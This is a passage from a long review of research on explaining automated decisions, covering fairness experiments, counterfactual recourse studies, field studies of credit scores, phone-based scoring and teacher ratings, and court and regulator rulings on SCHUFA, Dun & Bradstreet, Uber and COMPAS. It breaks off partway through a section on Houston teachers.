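| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |

These differences are again in perceived fairness, measured on a seven-point scale. Based on the second experiment's figures, an algorithm that holds a hearing and reasons in a way people can follow would seem about as fair as a human judge who does neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

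They detected no difference in how much interpretability helped human judges and algorithms, but Henning and Langenbach found that giving reasons specific to the applicant helped automated decisions more than human ones. These results probably don't conflict. The American participants learned that people could follow the reasoning but never learned what it was. The most similar German letters mentioned only the regulations or the general criteria, and these didn't help automated decisions significantly more than human ones either. Automated decisions benefited more only when people read why the particular applicant had failed.

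The two research teams that looked into what lay behind people's ratings also got different answers, but they were asking different questions. The Dublin researchers emphasise respect as the reason explanations raise trust. Chen and colleagues studied why people prefer human judges, and found that the preference had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John felt heard or understood. Both teams relied on statistical links between answers that the same people gave in one questionnaire, which is weak evidence of what causes what.

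The subject of the case affected fairness ratings roughly four times as much as being able to follow the reasoning did. People rated the procedure about 1.2 points fairer in the manslaughter story than in the camera story.

### Seeing one explanation or several

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation. One of their invented cases is Sarah, a 35-year-old driver whose insurer doesn't offer her its cheapest premium. The insurer could tell her:

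- how strongly each factor counted for or against her;
- how much each factor would have to change to alter the result;
- that a past customer called Claire, with a similar driving record, had an accident the following year;
- how the system treated other people of her age, sex or occupation.

In one online experiment, 325 UK adults each read a series of cases with a single style of explanation or none. The style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed, with a few exceptions, such as the perceived fairness of the process in loan cases. In another experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and their ratings of the styles differed clearly. They rated comparisons with a past customer worst, particularly against statements of what would have to change for a different decision. In a small laboratory study, one participant objected to judging a man by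 statistics about others because "he isn't the same person".

The larger experiment appears to compare the four explanation styles with each other, not with the group that got no explanation, so its result doesn't mean that explanations have no effect. With 65 people in each group, it could also easily miss a small effect. Henning and Langenbach likewise found little difference overall between stating a cause and stating a counterfactual, so the results are compatible. People seem to care whether they get a specific reason, but its form matters less to those who see only one.

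A refused applicant normally sees only one explanation, so she may be satisfied with a poor one, just as people in the manipulation experiments rated misleading explanations about as highly as ordinary ones. Asking recipients how satisfied they are is therefore a poor way to find out which explanation is best.

People who think the process is fair also tend to think the outcome is fair. Binns and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between thinking the process fair and thinking the person deserved the result, and in the German data the two fairness ratings correlated at 0.88. These correlations are a reason to worry that a better letter might make a wrong result seem deserved, though they don't establish that it does.

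### What participants in an imagined case can't know

Nobody in these experiments lost money or went to prison. Binns and colleagues note that their participants also couldn't ask for a human review or appeal, as someone facing a real decision might. A real appeal takes time and often a lawyer, while saying that one would appeal takes neither, so we can't infer a number of appeals from a fall from 5.26 to 4.33 on a scale of intentions.

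The samples have limits too. Henning and Langenbach, like Chen and colleagues, matched their participants to the national population on characteristics such as age and gender, but the online samples of Binns and colleagues contained almost twice as many women as men. Even a representative sample may include few people who have been in a position like John Smith's. Some participants also read carelessly. About one in eight in the American experiments couldn't correctly recall whether the decision was interpretable, which probably made the measured effect of interpretability smaller.

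A more serious problem is that participants know nothing about John Smith except what the story contains, so an explanation can't contradict anything they remember. By contrast, the loan applicant whose file contains defaults she never had would recognise the mistake as soon as a letter mentioned them. These experiments can measure how much explanations reassure people, but they leave out the main way an explanation exposes a factual error. Researchers could fix this by telling participants a fact about the case that the explanation then gets wrong.

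### Whether people understand the advice

Other experiments have tested what people can do with an explanation, which is easier to measure than fairness. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), asked 252 American adults to imagine being turned down for loans. Half received ordinary counterfactuals with exact values, such as an income of $854. The other half received ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. An applicant whose income turns out to be $900 can know from the range, but not from the exact value, that she will get the loan, provided the other details of her application also stay within their ranges.

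Each participant answered 12 questions about further loan decisions. They had to pick the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the result of a new application, and identify which detail of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal. People shown ranges answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for people shown exact values. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines made no clear difference to their understanding, but people who saw number lines finished in about six minutes, compared with about eight for people who saw sentences.

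Some of this advantage comes from the test itself, because a range contains more information than a single value and several of the questions asked what would happen if the details changed. Still, applicants need to know how such changes would affect the decision. Of the 125 people given exact values, 45 said they relied on whichever option seemed closest to the suggested one. This method is unreliable because a model can approve one application and refuse another that is nearly identical.

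People with ranges also felt they understood the system better, rating their understanding at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5. People who felt they understood more, or who gave more confident answers, tended to get more questions right, but these two measures together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. VanNostrand and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on college admissions, by Cheng and colleagues, in which explanations improved people's understanding of the system without making them feel they understood it better. People's own reports are therefore only a rough guide to how well they understand a system.

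### Whether people act on it well

Understanding an explanation doesn't guarantee a good plan. Barocas and colleagues warned that a lender can't give good advice without knowing about the applicant's life. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) describes an experiment on that problem.

Participants played careers advisers to students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in four skills, and the adviser could choose up to four courses, each worth one star. The plan had to get the student accepted quickly, because the students were short of money and might lose their homes. The model that selected interns did not account for the course timetable. Following its counterfactual took two semesters in some cases and three in others, even though different courses would have been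 enough after two in the latter cases.

Three experiments with about 100 people each compared a simple ranked list of the three most important skills with other explanations. In each cell with two figures, the second is for the ranked list.

| Explanation compared with the ranked list | Successful plans | Average semesters when the timetable clashed with the advice | Share who preferred it to the list |
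|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten of the successful plans based on one counterfactual took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on the ranked list. Most people given a counterfactual simply followed it, while those given a ranked list had to work out a plan themselves and more often mentioned the student's need to hurry.

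Most participants nevertheless preferred the counterfactual, because it was specific and made choosing easier. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that people dislike ranked lists because using them takes more effort. So a lender that chose a format by asking customers which they liked could give them the one that led to slower plans.

People made the most successful plans when shown two counterfactuals. If one of the two fitted the timetable, they mostly chose it and finished in 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with the ranked list. But nearly everyone followed one of the two even when neither fitted, and some felt they had no choice. This supports giving applicants several options that differ in what they require.

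Upadhyay and colleagues put most weight on speed in the cases where the timetable clashed, because they think real advice will nearly always miss something important about a person's life. That is plausible, but they designed the clash, so we can't infer from its effect how often or how badly real advice goes wrong. An applicant who can reapply only once might care more about succeeding than about speed, and two counterfactuals would then be better for her than a ranked list. The participants were planning for invented students. They all had some explanation, so the experiments don't show how much better any explanation is than none.

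### Explanations for the people who decide

An explanation can also change the decision itself if a loan officer or judge sees it before deciding. Most experiments on this have measured accuracy. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate, as with the neurosurgeons who graded tumours. Zhang and colleagues found that the only explanations that significantly affected trust were statements of how confident the AI was, and that explanations could make joint decisions less accurate.

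In an experiment by Lee and Chew, cited by Upadhyay and colleagues, clinicians and laypeople relied less on wrong AI assessments when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw which features had mattered. But VanNostrand and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations helped people predict what a model would do but made them worse at noticing its mistakes. A loan officer given such explanations might feel she understood the system and still miss refusals she ought to overturn.

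A person can become more accurate overall while treating one group worse, so none of this establishes whether explanations make decisions fairer. To test fairness directly, Daish and colleagues showed 48 American adults with no special expertise profiles based on COMPAS records, each with a photograph, and asked whether they would grant parole. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group.

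The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts. This let the researchers control what people saw, but it meant that neither the advice nor the charts could help anyone make a better decision.

People were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three conditions. For each person, Daish and colleagues measured how much accuracy differed between the two groups of candidates, regardless of which group the person judged more accurately.

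| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points |
| With a recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points |
| With a recommendation and a bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points |

They conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer. But luck alone would produce most of the improvement in the table, because the number of decisions doubled at each step, and a gap measured this way shrinks as that number grows, even if nobody is biased. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and treats everybody alike will still do better on one group by luck. The gap averages about 27 points with four candidates from each group, about 20 with eight and about 14 with 16.

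Daish and colleagues considered this problem and report that they found no significant effect in a simulation they ran before the study. Two of their results still suggest that the gaps shrank by luck. The gap between men and women shrank about as much as the racial gap, although the charts concerned only ethnicity, and both gaps also shrank when people received recommendations without any chart. The researchers say it is unclear why people's decisions became fairer.

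They also report that refusals of parole were correct more often when people had the charts (63 per cent) than when they decided alone (45 per cent). This is hard to reconcile with the unchanged accuracy. Half of the candidates had gone on to reoffend, so people who were right 60 per cent of the time overall must have been right in more than half of their refusals. The 45 per cent may be low because of how people who refused hardly anyone were counted in the average.

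The charts made the software harder to use and didn't make people more confident. People correctly identified how much bias a chart showed in 65 per cent of cases, and which group the bias harmed in 60 per cent. A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and use an AI with a real bias, so that someone who understood the chart could correct for the bias.

Professionals may also react differently from paid volunteers. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study by Yacoby and colleagues in which judges assessed the risk of releasing people before trial. The judges at first misread the counterfactual explanations and eventually ignored them, relying on their own expertise. Volunteers whose only task is to read profiles and charts probably pay more attention to explanations than busy judges would, so even a well-designed online experiment could overestimate how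 much explanations affect real decisions.

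## Field studies of people who were told how they were scored

Three field studies followed people who, unlike volunteers reading invented cases, had money or a job at stake: student-loan borrowers in the United States, smartphone owners in Nairobi, and teachers in Washington, D.C. Each group learned something different about how it was scored.

### Borrowers who looked up their credit score

In June 2015 Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company, began showing customers their FICO scores, which lenders commonly use to judge creditworthiness. The web page also gave two "reason codes", short phrases such as "Number of accounts with delinquency". Any customer could log in and look, but many didn't know they could. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) report an experiment in which the company emailed about 327,000 randomly chosen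 borrowers every quarter to say that an updated score was available. The emails didn't contain the score. Another 43,000 borrowers got no emails.

| After one year | Without emails | Effect of the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Had looked at the score page | 12.4% | +8.1 points |
| Had a payment at least 30 days late in the past six months | 17.5% | −0.73 points |
| Average FICO score | 676 | +0.67 |
| Score of at least 620, a common cut-off for mortgages | 82.2% | +0.42 points |

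The effects are small partly because more than half of the borrowers never opened an email that year. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that people who looked at the page because of the emails became 9 percentage points less likely to pay late. They divide the fall in late payments by the rise in viewing (0.73 ÷ 8.1 = 0.09), which assumes that the emails affected late payment only through the page. But an email from a lender may also remind someone to pay a bill. Varying the wording made no difference, though every version came from the lender and mentioned credit, so each could have worked as a reminder. The effect of seeing the score could therefore be well below 9 points.

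The borrowers seem to have learned more about their own scores than about what affects a score. In a survey of 3,511 of them, 59 per cent of those who got emails knew roughly what their score was, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Those who got emails were also less likely to overestimate it. The emails didn't improve their knowledge of which habits are good for a credit score, but over 90 per cent already knew the answer to nearly every question about that.

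It is harder to tell whether the reason codes helped, because everyone who opened the page saw them beside the score. About three in ten borrowers had codes they could not act on, such as "Length of time accounts have been established". The emails appear to have reduced late payments even in this group, by about 0.4 points, though the evidence is weak. The reduction was about twice as large among people with a code they could act on, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So the score probably had some effect even without a useful reason, but the study can't establish how much a personal reason adds.

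Most of the benefit went to people with fairly low scores, between 600 and 638. Their late payments fell by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for everyone else. The tenth of borrowers with the lowest scores gained much less, perhaps because they were already further behind on their payments. Two-thirds of their overdue accounts were at least 90 days late.

Paying on time is a real improvement, regardless of its effect on a credit score. But Homonoff and colleagues saw only credit records, so they can't rule out that some people kept up their payments by running down their savings. The effect on late payments had faded by the end of the second year, although the small rise in scores remained.

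### Phone users who learned the formula

FICO's formula stayed secret. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid people in Kenya according to a formula and showed some of them the formula.

Their 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Digital lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan, and at the time about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid people if their phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner. Payments ranged from 50 to 1,000 shillings a week, and the average was about the size of a typical digital loan.

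In some weeks participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, and in others they also saw the formula. In an example from the paper's 2026 appendix, the formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. Barocas and colleagues thought firms were unlikely to offer this kind of tool.

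Disclosing a standard formula made it perform 23 per cent worse, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Performance depends on the gap between what the formula paid someone and what it should have paid, given their actual income or other characteristic.

Björkegren and colleagues also tested a formula designed for disclosure. They first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to find out how far each would shift. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, each US cent offered per text produced about 25 extra texts a week, while a cent for each person called during working hours added only half a person. They then assumed that someone who would naturally do x of something does

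x + β/c

when the formula pays β for each unit, where c measures how costly the behaviour is to change. A standard method chooses the β that best predicts income from x. The new method chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is the right payment and α is a fixed amount that everyone gets. In other words, it looks for the formula that will work best after people have reacted to it. This generally means giving less weight to things like texts, which are cheap to send. Disclosure made these formulas perform only 9.3 per cent worse, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

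Gaming makes the formula less accurate because some people find it easier than others. If everyone gamed equally, the formula could subtract the same amount from each person. The 2020 version estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as one at the 10th, and that people who rated their own technical skills highly had an advantage of about 10 per cent. Suppose two women have the same income and the formula rewards phone calls. If one makes 20 extra calls and the other makes 8, the first gets more money because she is better at gaming. So even this concrete formula didn't meet Vredenburgh's condition that competitors be equally well placed to use an explanation.

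Keeping a formula secret doesn't make people equal either, because some can still learn it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who spent months testing a digital lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. They also mention a Colombian welfare programme where local officials learned the eligibility rule, and the manipulation that followed was worth 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

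The 23 per cent figure probably overstates what an ordinary lender would lose by disclosing its formula. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so the Kenyan participants could respond only by gaming, whereas a borrower who stops missing payments becomes a better credit risk. The formulas were also weak to begin with, since the 12 kinds of phone behaviour in the 2020 version together explained just over 2 per cent of the variation in income. But participants who didn't see the formula still knew what the app was meant to detect and may have guessed some of the formula, so the comparison leaves out any gaming that happened without disclosure.

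Cordasco and Véliz's objection to detailed explanations depends on how much they reduce accuracy. In Nairobi, the researchers avoided more than half of that loss by planning for disclosure from the start. A lender that says it can't publish its formula because people would game it should therefore have to say whether it has tried to build one that stays accurate once people know how it works.

### Teachers who knew the standards but not the whole score

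The teachers in Washington had the most at stake. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh describes IMPACT, the system that rated them, as a model nobody could explain. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Dee and Wyckoff (2013) describe it as having written standards, classroom visits and coaches to help teachers meet expectations. Both can be accurate because they describe different parts of the score.

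Classroom observations made up three-quarters of the score for about 83 per cent of general-education teachers. School administrators made three visits and an expert from outside the school made two, all using the same written criteria, such as explaining content clearly and checking that pupils understood. A teacher with a low mark could read the criteria and work on meeting them.

The other 17 per cent taught reading or maths to pupils in grades 4 to 8. Half of their score was "individual value added", a statistical estimate of how much they contributed to their pupils' test results, after allowing for the characteristics of the pupils and their classmates. This is presumably the measure that Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, said the city couldn't explain. A teacher can't tell from a low value-added score what to do differently in class.

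The total determined what happened to a teacher:

| Score (100 to 400) | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 175 | Ineffective | Immediate dismissal |
| 175 to 249 | Minimally effective | Dismissal unless the next rating is higher |
| 250 to 349 | Effective | None |
| 350 or more | Highly effective | A bonus of up to $25,000, and a permanent rise after two such years in a row |

Value added, the opaque half of the score, could decide a teacher's career. The district marked each part from 1 to 4, took the weighted average and multiplied it by 100. A teacher with the lowest value-added mark got 50 points from that half, so she needed a perfect 4 on everything else to reach 250. The district also changed how it converted value-added estimates into marks. Exactly average value added earned a 2.5 in the first two years and a 3 in the third, so a teacher at the average gained 25 points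 on the total without changing anything.

Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers who scored just below a cut-off with those who scored just above it. Teachers who score 249 and 250 are probably much alike, but only the first group faces the threat of dismissal. That threat increased the share of low-rated teachers who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, a rise of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations the following year. At the upper cut-off, the prospect of a permanent pay rise improved performance by 0.24 standard deviations.

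Some teachers improved and others left, and the two effects are hard to separate. If most of those who quit expected another low rating, the remaining teachers would look better on average even if none had improved. WWC (2014), a review by the US government's What Works Clearinghouse, found that the 2013 paper didn't meet its standards because the paper lacked the information needed to check for such problems.

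There is little sign of outright cheating. Administrators announced only their first visit in advance, and independent firms found serious test violations in no more than a dozen classrooms a year. But Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement with the same ratings that put teachers' jobs at risk, so a teacher who learned to do what observers reward would score higher whether or not her pupils learned more.

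The study compares teachers on either side of a cut-off who had received the same kind of information, so it measures the effect of threats and rewards rather than of explanations. The results also hold when Dee and Wyckoff leave out everyone with an individual value-added score. They therefore mostly describe teachers who could see the main standards they were judged by, which fits Vredenburgh's claim that people need to know the rules to meet them. The results don't answer Bax's complaint, because they don't show whether teachers under threat improved less when they couldn't interpret half of their score.

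### How to test the reasons themselves

None of these studies examined what people did after being told why they were refused something. The borrowers hadn't been turned down for anything, and the phone users saw the formula before it determined their pay. Someone who loses a loan, a job or access to a delivery platform hears the reason only after the decision.

A lender could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to one of four letters:

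- its ordinary notice, with whatever reasons the law already requires;
- the same notice with a polite paragraph that contains no information;
- the notice with the general rule;
- the notice with the facts that tipped the decision and the data the lender holds on the applicant.

The empty paragraph matters because Henning and Langenbach found that people rate a refusal as fairer even when the reason given is uninformative. Half of each group should also get the name of someone who can reopen the case. Otherwise a useful explanation could appear to have no effect only because people had no one to complain to.

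Researchers would also have to know which refusals were mistaken. Independent reviewers could check every file without knowing which letter the applicant had received. The researchers could then count complaints separately for people with and without a mistake in their file, because a rise in one group could cancel out a fall in the other.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose one refusal in 20 rests on a mistake, and a better letter raises the share of those mistakes that the lender corrects from 10 to 20 per cent. Detecting this increase reliably would take about 200 mistaken refusals in each group, which means sending each letter to about 4,000 refused applicants. Checking their files would be a lot of work, but the trial would involve far fewer people than Sallie Mae emailed.

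To study recourse, researchers would need to follow applicants for a year or two and record who reapplied, who got a loan and who repaid it. They should also ask what people gave up to follow the advice, since a credit file won't show that someone left college to earn more. They should report results separately for people with and without an adviser, because the Kenyan experiment suggests that those who are already skilled may gain most.

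Applicants who are told the general rule can pass it on to people who received a different letter. The lender could deal with this by disclosing the rule only in some cities. A delivery platform could run a similar trial on workers it removes, counting the days until each one is working again. Employers would find it harder, because a rejected applicant rarely gets a second chance at the same vacancy, so researchers would have to ask whether she found work elsewhere.

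## What courts and regulators have decided about access to the reasoning

Someone who gets a useless explanation, or none, can sometimes ask a regulator or a court for a better one. The rulings show who held the reasoning, what they had to disclose, and whether the disclosure helped the person who asked. These cases aren't a representative sample, since only unusually persistent people get that far.

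Most European cases rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where the GDPR allows such decisions, for example because a contract requires them, people can usually demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 lets them ask for the data held on them and for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much that phrase required.

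### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes what happened when she asked why.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose anything more. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she couldn't tell from this how the company had arrived at her score.

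The decision was final, but CK got nothing from it. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it and concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had provided no new information. CK then sued to have the decision enforced. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over, and the expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
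- the formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the company's account was accurate.

There was good reason to check the information CK had received. It showed her to have very good credit, but the assessment used to refuse her implied that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet seemed to have explained a score that played no part in the refusal. The Vienna court pointed out that a right to information would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone being able to tell. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

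### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must explain even a complex system, and the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

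The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful. A lender can't meet this requirement with a respectable reason that didn't affect the score, so the justifications Muralidharan and Savulescu propose could accompany an explanation but not replace it. If the Vienna court confirmed two conflicting results, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

The judges suggested that telling CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be clear enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, with the limits described earlier. If the score depended on her age, address and sex, a counterfactual about any of these might give her grounds for a complaint. But Dun & Bradstreet would presumably choose which one she saw, and the judgment sets no rule for choosing among several true counterfactuals.

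CK can check her personal data under the ordinary right of access, but the judges didn't endorse the expert's longer list. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* doubts that this helps consumers. Few applicants could follow a formula, but a consumer group or a paid expert could follow it for them, as Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts assumes. The ruling leaves such experts with little to analyse. It may not completely rule out disclosing the formula, though, since the judges said only that a formula isn't a sufficient explanation.

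### Who decides whether something is a trade secret

When a company withholds its reasoning as a trade secret, only the company knows how much an explanation would give away. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been the subject of reasonable steps to keep it secret. An applicant who can't see a scoring method can't judge whether it meets that definition, so a lender could hide an embarrassing rule by claiming to protect a valuable one, and the applicant couldn't dispute it.

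The Court of Justice ruled that companies can't decide for themselves how much of an explanation to withhold. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. She may get all or part of it, but secrecy can't be a reason to tell her nothing. Austrian law had generally denied people access where it would compromise a business secret, but the judges held that a country can't settle the matter in advance.

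This is an improvement for CK because someone independent can now compare the company's explanation with its formula, but she has to rely on that person's competence. The city of Vienna had accepted information that a federal court found inadequate, and the Vienna judges needed an expert to identify what was missing.

The Court of Justice interprets the law but doesn't decide the dispute, so the case went back to Vienna. By then more than five years had passed since CK first won. Her case had established a right that people across the EU can use, but whether she would get an explanation herself still depended on further court proceedings.

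### When one company has the score and another makes the decision

CK's rights depended on an earlier case about SCHUFA, the company that produces most German consumer credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

If SCHUFA had been right, she could not have got the reasons from anyone. The lender made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain the decision. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive for what the lender does, in which case the restrictions in Article 22 apply to the scoring company.

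In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an applicant who was refused a loan after receiving a score of 85.96 per cent. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the judges found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the specific factors and weights behind the score. They required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain it more fully. Most people would probably think 85.96 per cent is a good score, so the applicant could have learned very little from the number alone.

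The word "decisive" created another difficulty, because a refused applicant had to show that the score had determined the result, but the bank had the evidence. Some German courts ruled that SCHUFA didn't have to help, because it didn't know how the bank had decided either.

### The German ruling of October 2026

In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sided with SCHUFA, letting the claimant see her data but not the formula, which the judges treated as a trade secret. She had at first failed to get finance for a car because SCHUFA had passed on false information about her. In an interview published by the University of Oldenburg, *I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*, the legal scholar Jürgen Taeger discusses why the judges thought the formula deserved protection.

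The same court returned to the subject on 21 October 2026, in four cases that Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, describes from the written judgments. In 2023 each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA with:

- the data it held on them;
- the scores it had sent to businesses in the previous 12 months;
- a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history;
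- a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

This is more than most refused applicants in this field see, but it doesn't show how much each type of data counted. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. The Federal Court overturned that order and sent all four cases back to Dresden, so SCHUFA formally won.

The reasons were less favourable to the company. If a score was decisive in an applicant's refusal, SCHUFA must tell the applicant what rating it gave each type of data and how much each rating counted relative to the others. It can't avoid this duty by calling its method a business secret. The judges also named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

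Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), describes a new standard of proof: courts can presume that a SCHUFA score caused a lender's refusal if the refusal came shortly after SCHUFA sent the score. The applicant no longer needs the bank's internal records to prove this.

Hubrig objects that people can demand this deeper explanation only after a score has harmed them. Someone who just wants to know how SCHUFA weighs her data has no such right. The judges also doubted that the right covers the base score, the only score meant for consumers' own use. So the ruling helps people who want to contest a refusal much more than those who want to plan ahead, like Vaassen's student who can't tell which courses to take.

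None of the four claimants has gained anything yet. The Dresden court has to determine whether each score was decisive, and the claimants have to rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The disputed letters are three years old, and SCHUFA has been replacing the scoring model behind them since spring 2026.

SCHUFA's new score may matter more to most Germans than the judgments. The old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025), which also mention over 100 criteria that were partly hard to explain. The new score uses 12. Hubrig calls them only supposedly transparent, but 12 published criteria are easier to follow than more than 250 secret ones. It is unclear how much the courts contributed to this change. SCHUFA dates its move towards transparency to 2022, before the Court of Justice ruled against it but after the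 case had begun.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for how it removed drivers from its platform. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers couldn't earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

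The French regulator, CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that a human rights group brought it a collective complaint from more than 170 Uber drivers in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that no human had taken part in the decisions to deactivate drivers, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about those decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told reporters that drivers "were deactivated without warning", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

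The fine is under appeal. No court has yet given a final judgment, and Uber has stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice of 8 October 2026 from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

Uber's case differs from CK's because the basic rule was easy to state. A driver with low ratings could understand the problem without a SHAP breakdown, but he needed a warning while he could still improve and someone who could check whether the ratings were fair. A driver accused of fraud needed to know what he had allegedly done and to have a person consider his answer, because even a perfect explanation would have been little use if it came from the same software that had blocked him.

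Uber has changed its practice, which may benefit current drivers. The original complainants have gained less, because the incidents date from 2018 to 2022 and the fine goes to the state. Any driver who wants compensation for lost income has to claim it separately.

### A sentence and a dismissal in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. People who object to a secret score used by a public body usually rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, with mixed results.

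Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, and that it was unfair to use his sex in the calculation.

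In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that he could see his risk scores and check the facts behind them, which came from public records and his own answers. It also accepted that the judge would have given him the same sentence without the scores. But checking the facts wouldn't have revealed a mistake in the formula or shown how much his sex had affected the scores.

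The judges in the appeal couldn't see the reasoning either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The company that makes COMPAS had asked to submit a brief, but the court refused.

The court required warnings rather than disclosure. Sentencing reports that contain COMPAS scores must tell judges, among other things, that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Loomis's sentence stood, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The warnings might make later judges more cautious, but judges still can't tell whether the formula is wrong about a particular defendant.

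Teachers in Houston did better in court. Their school district rated them with a value-added model, similar in purpose to the one in Washington, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company SAS supplied the model and treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce a score.

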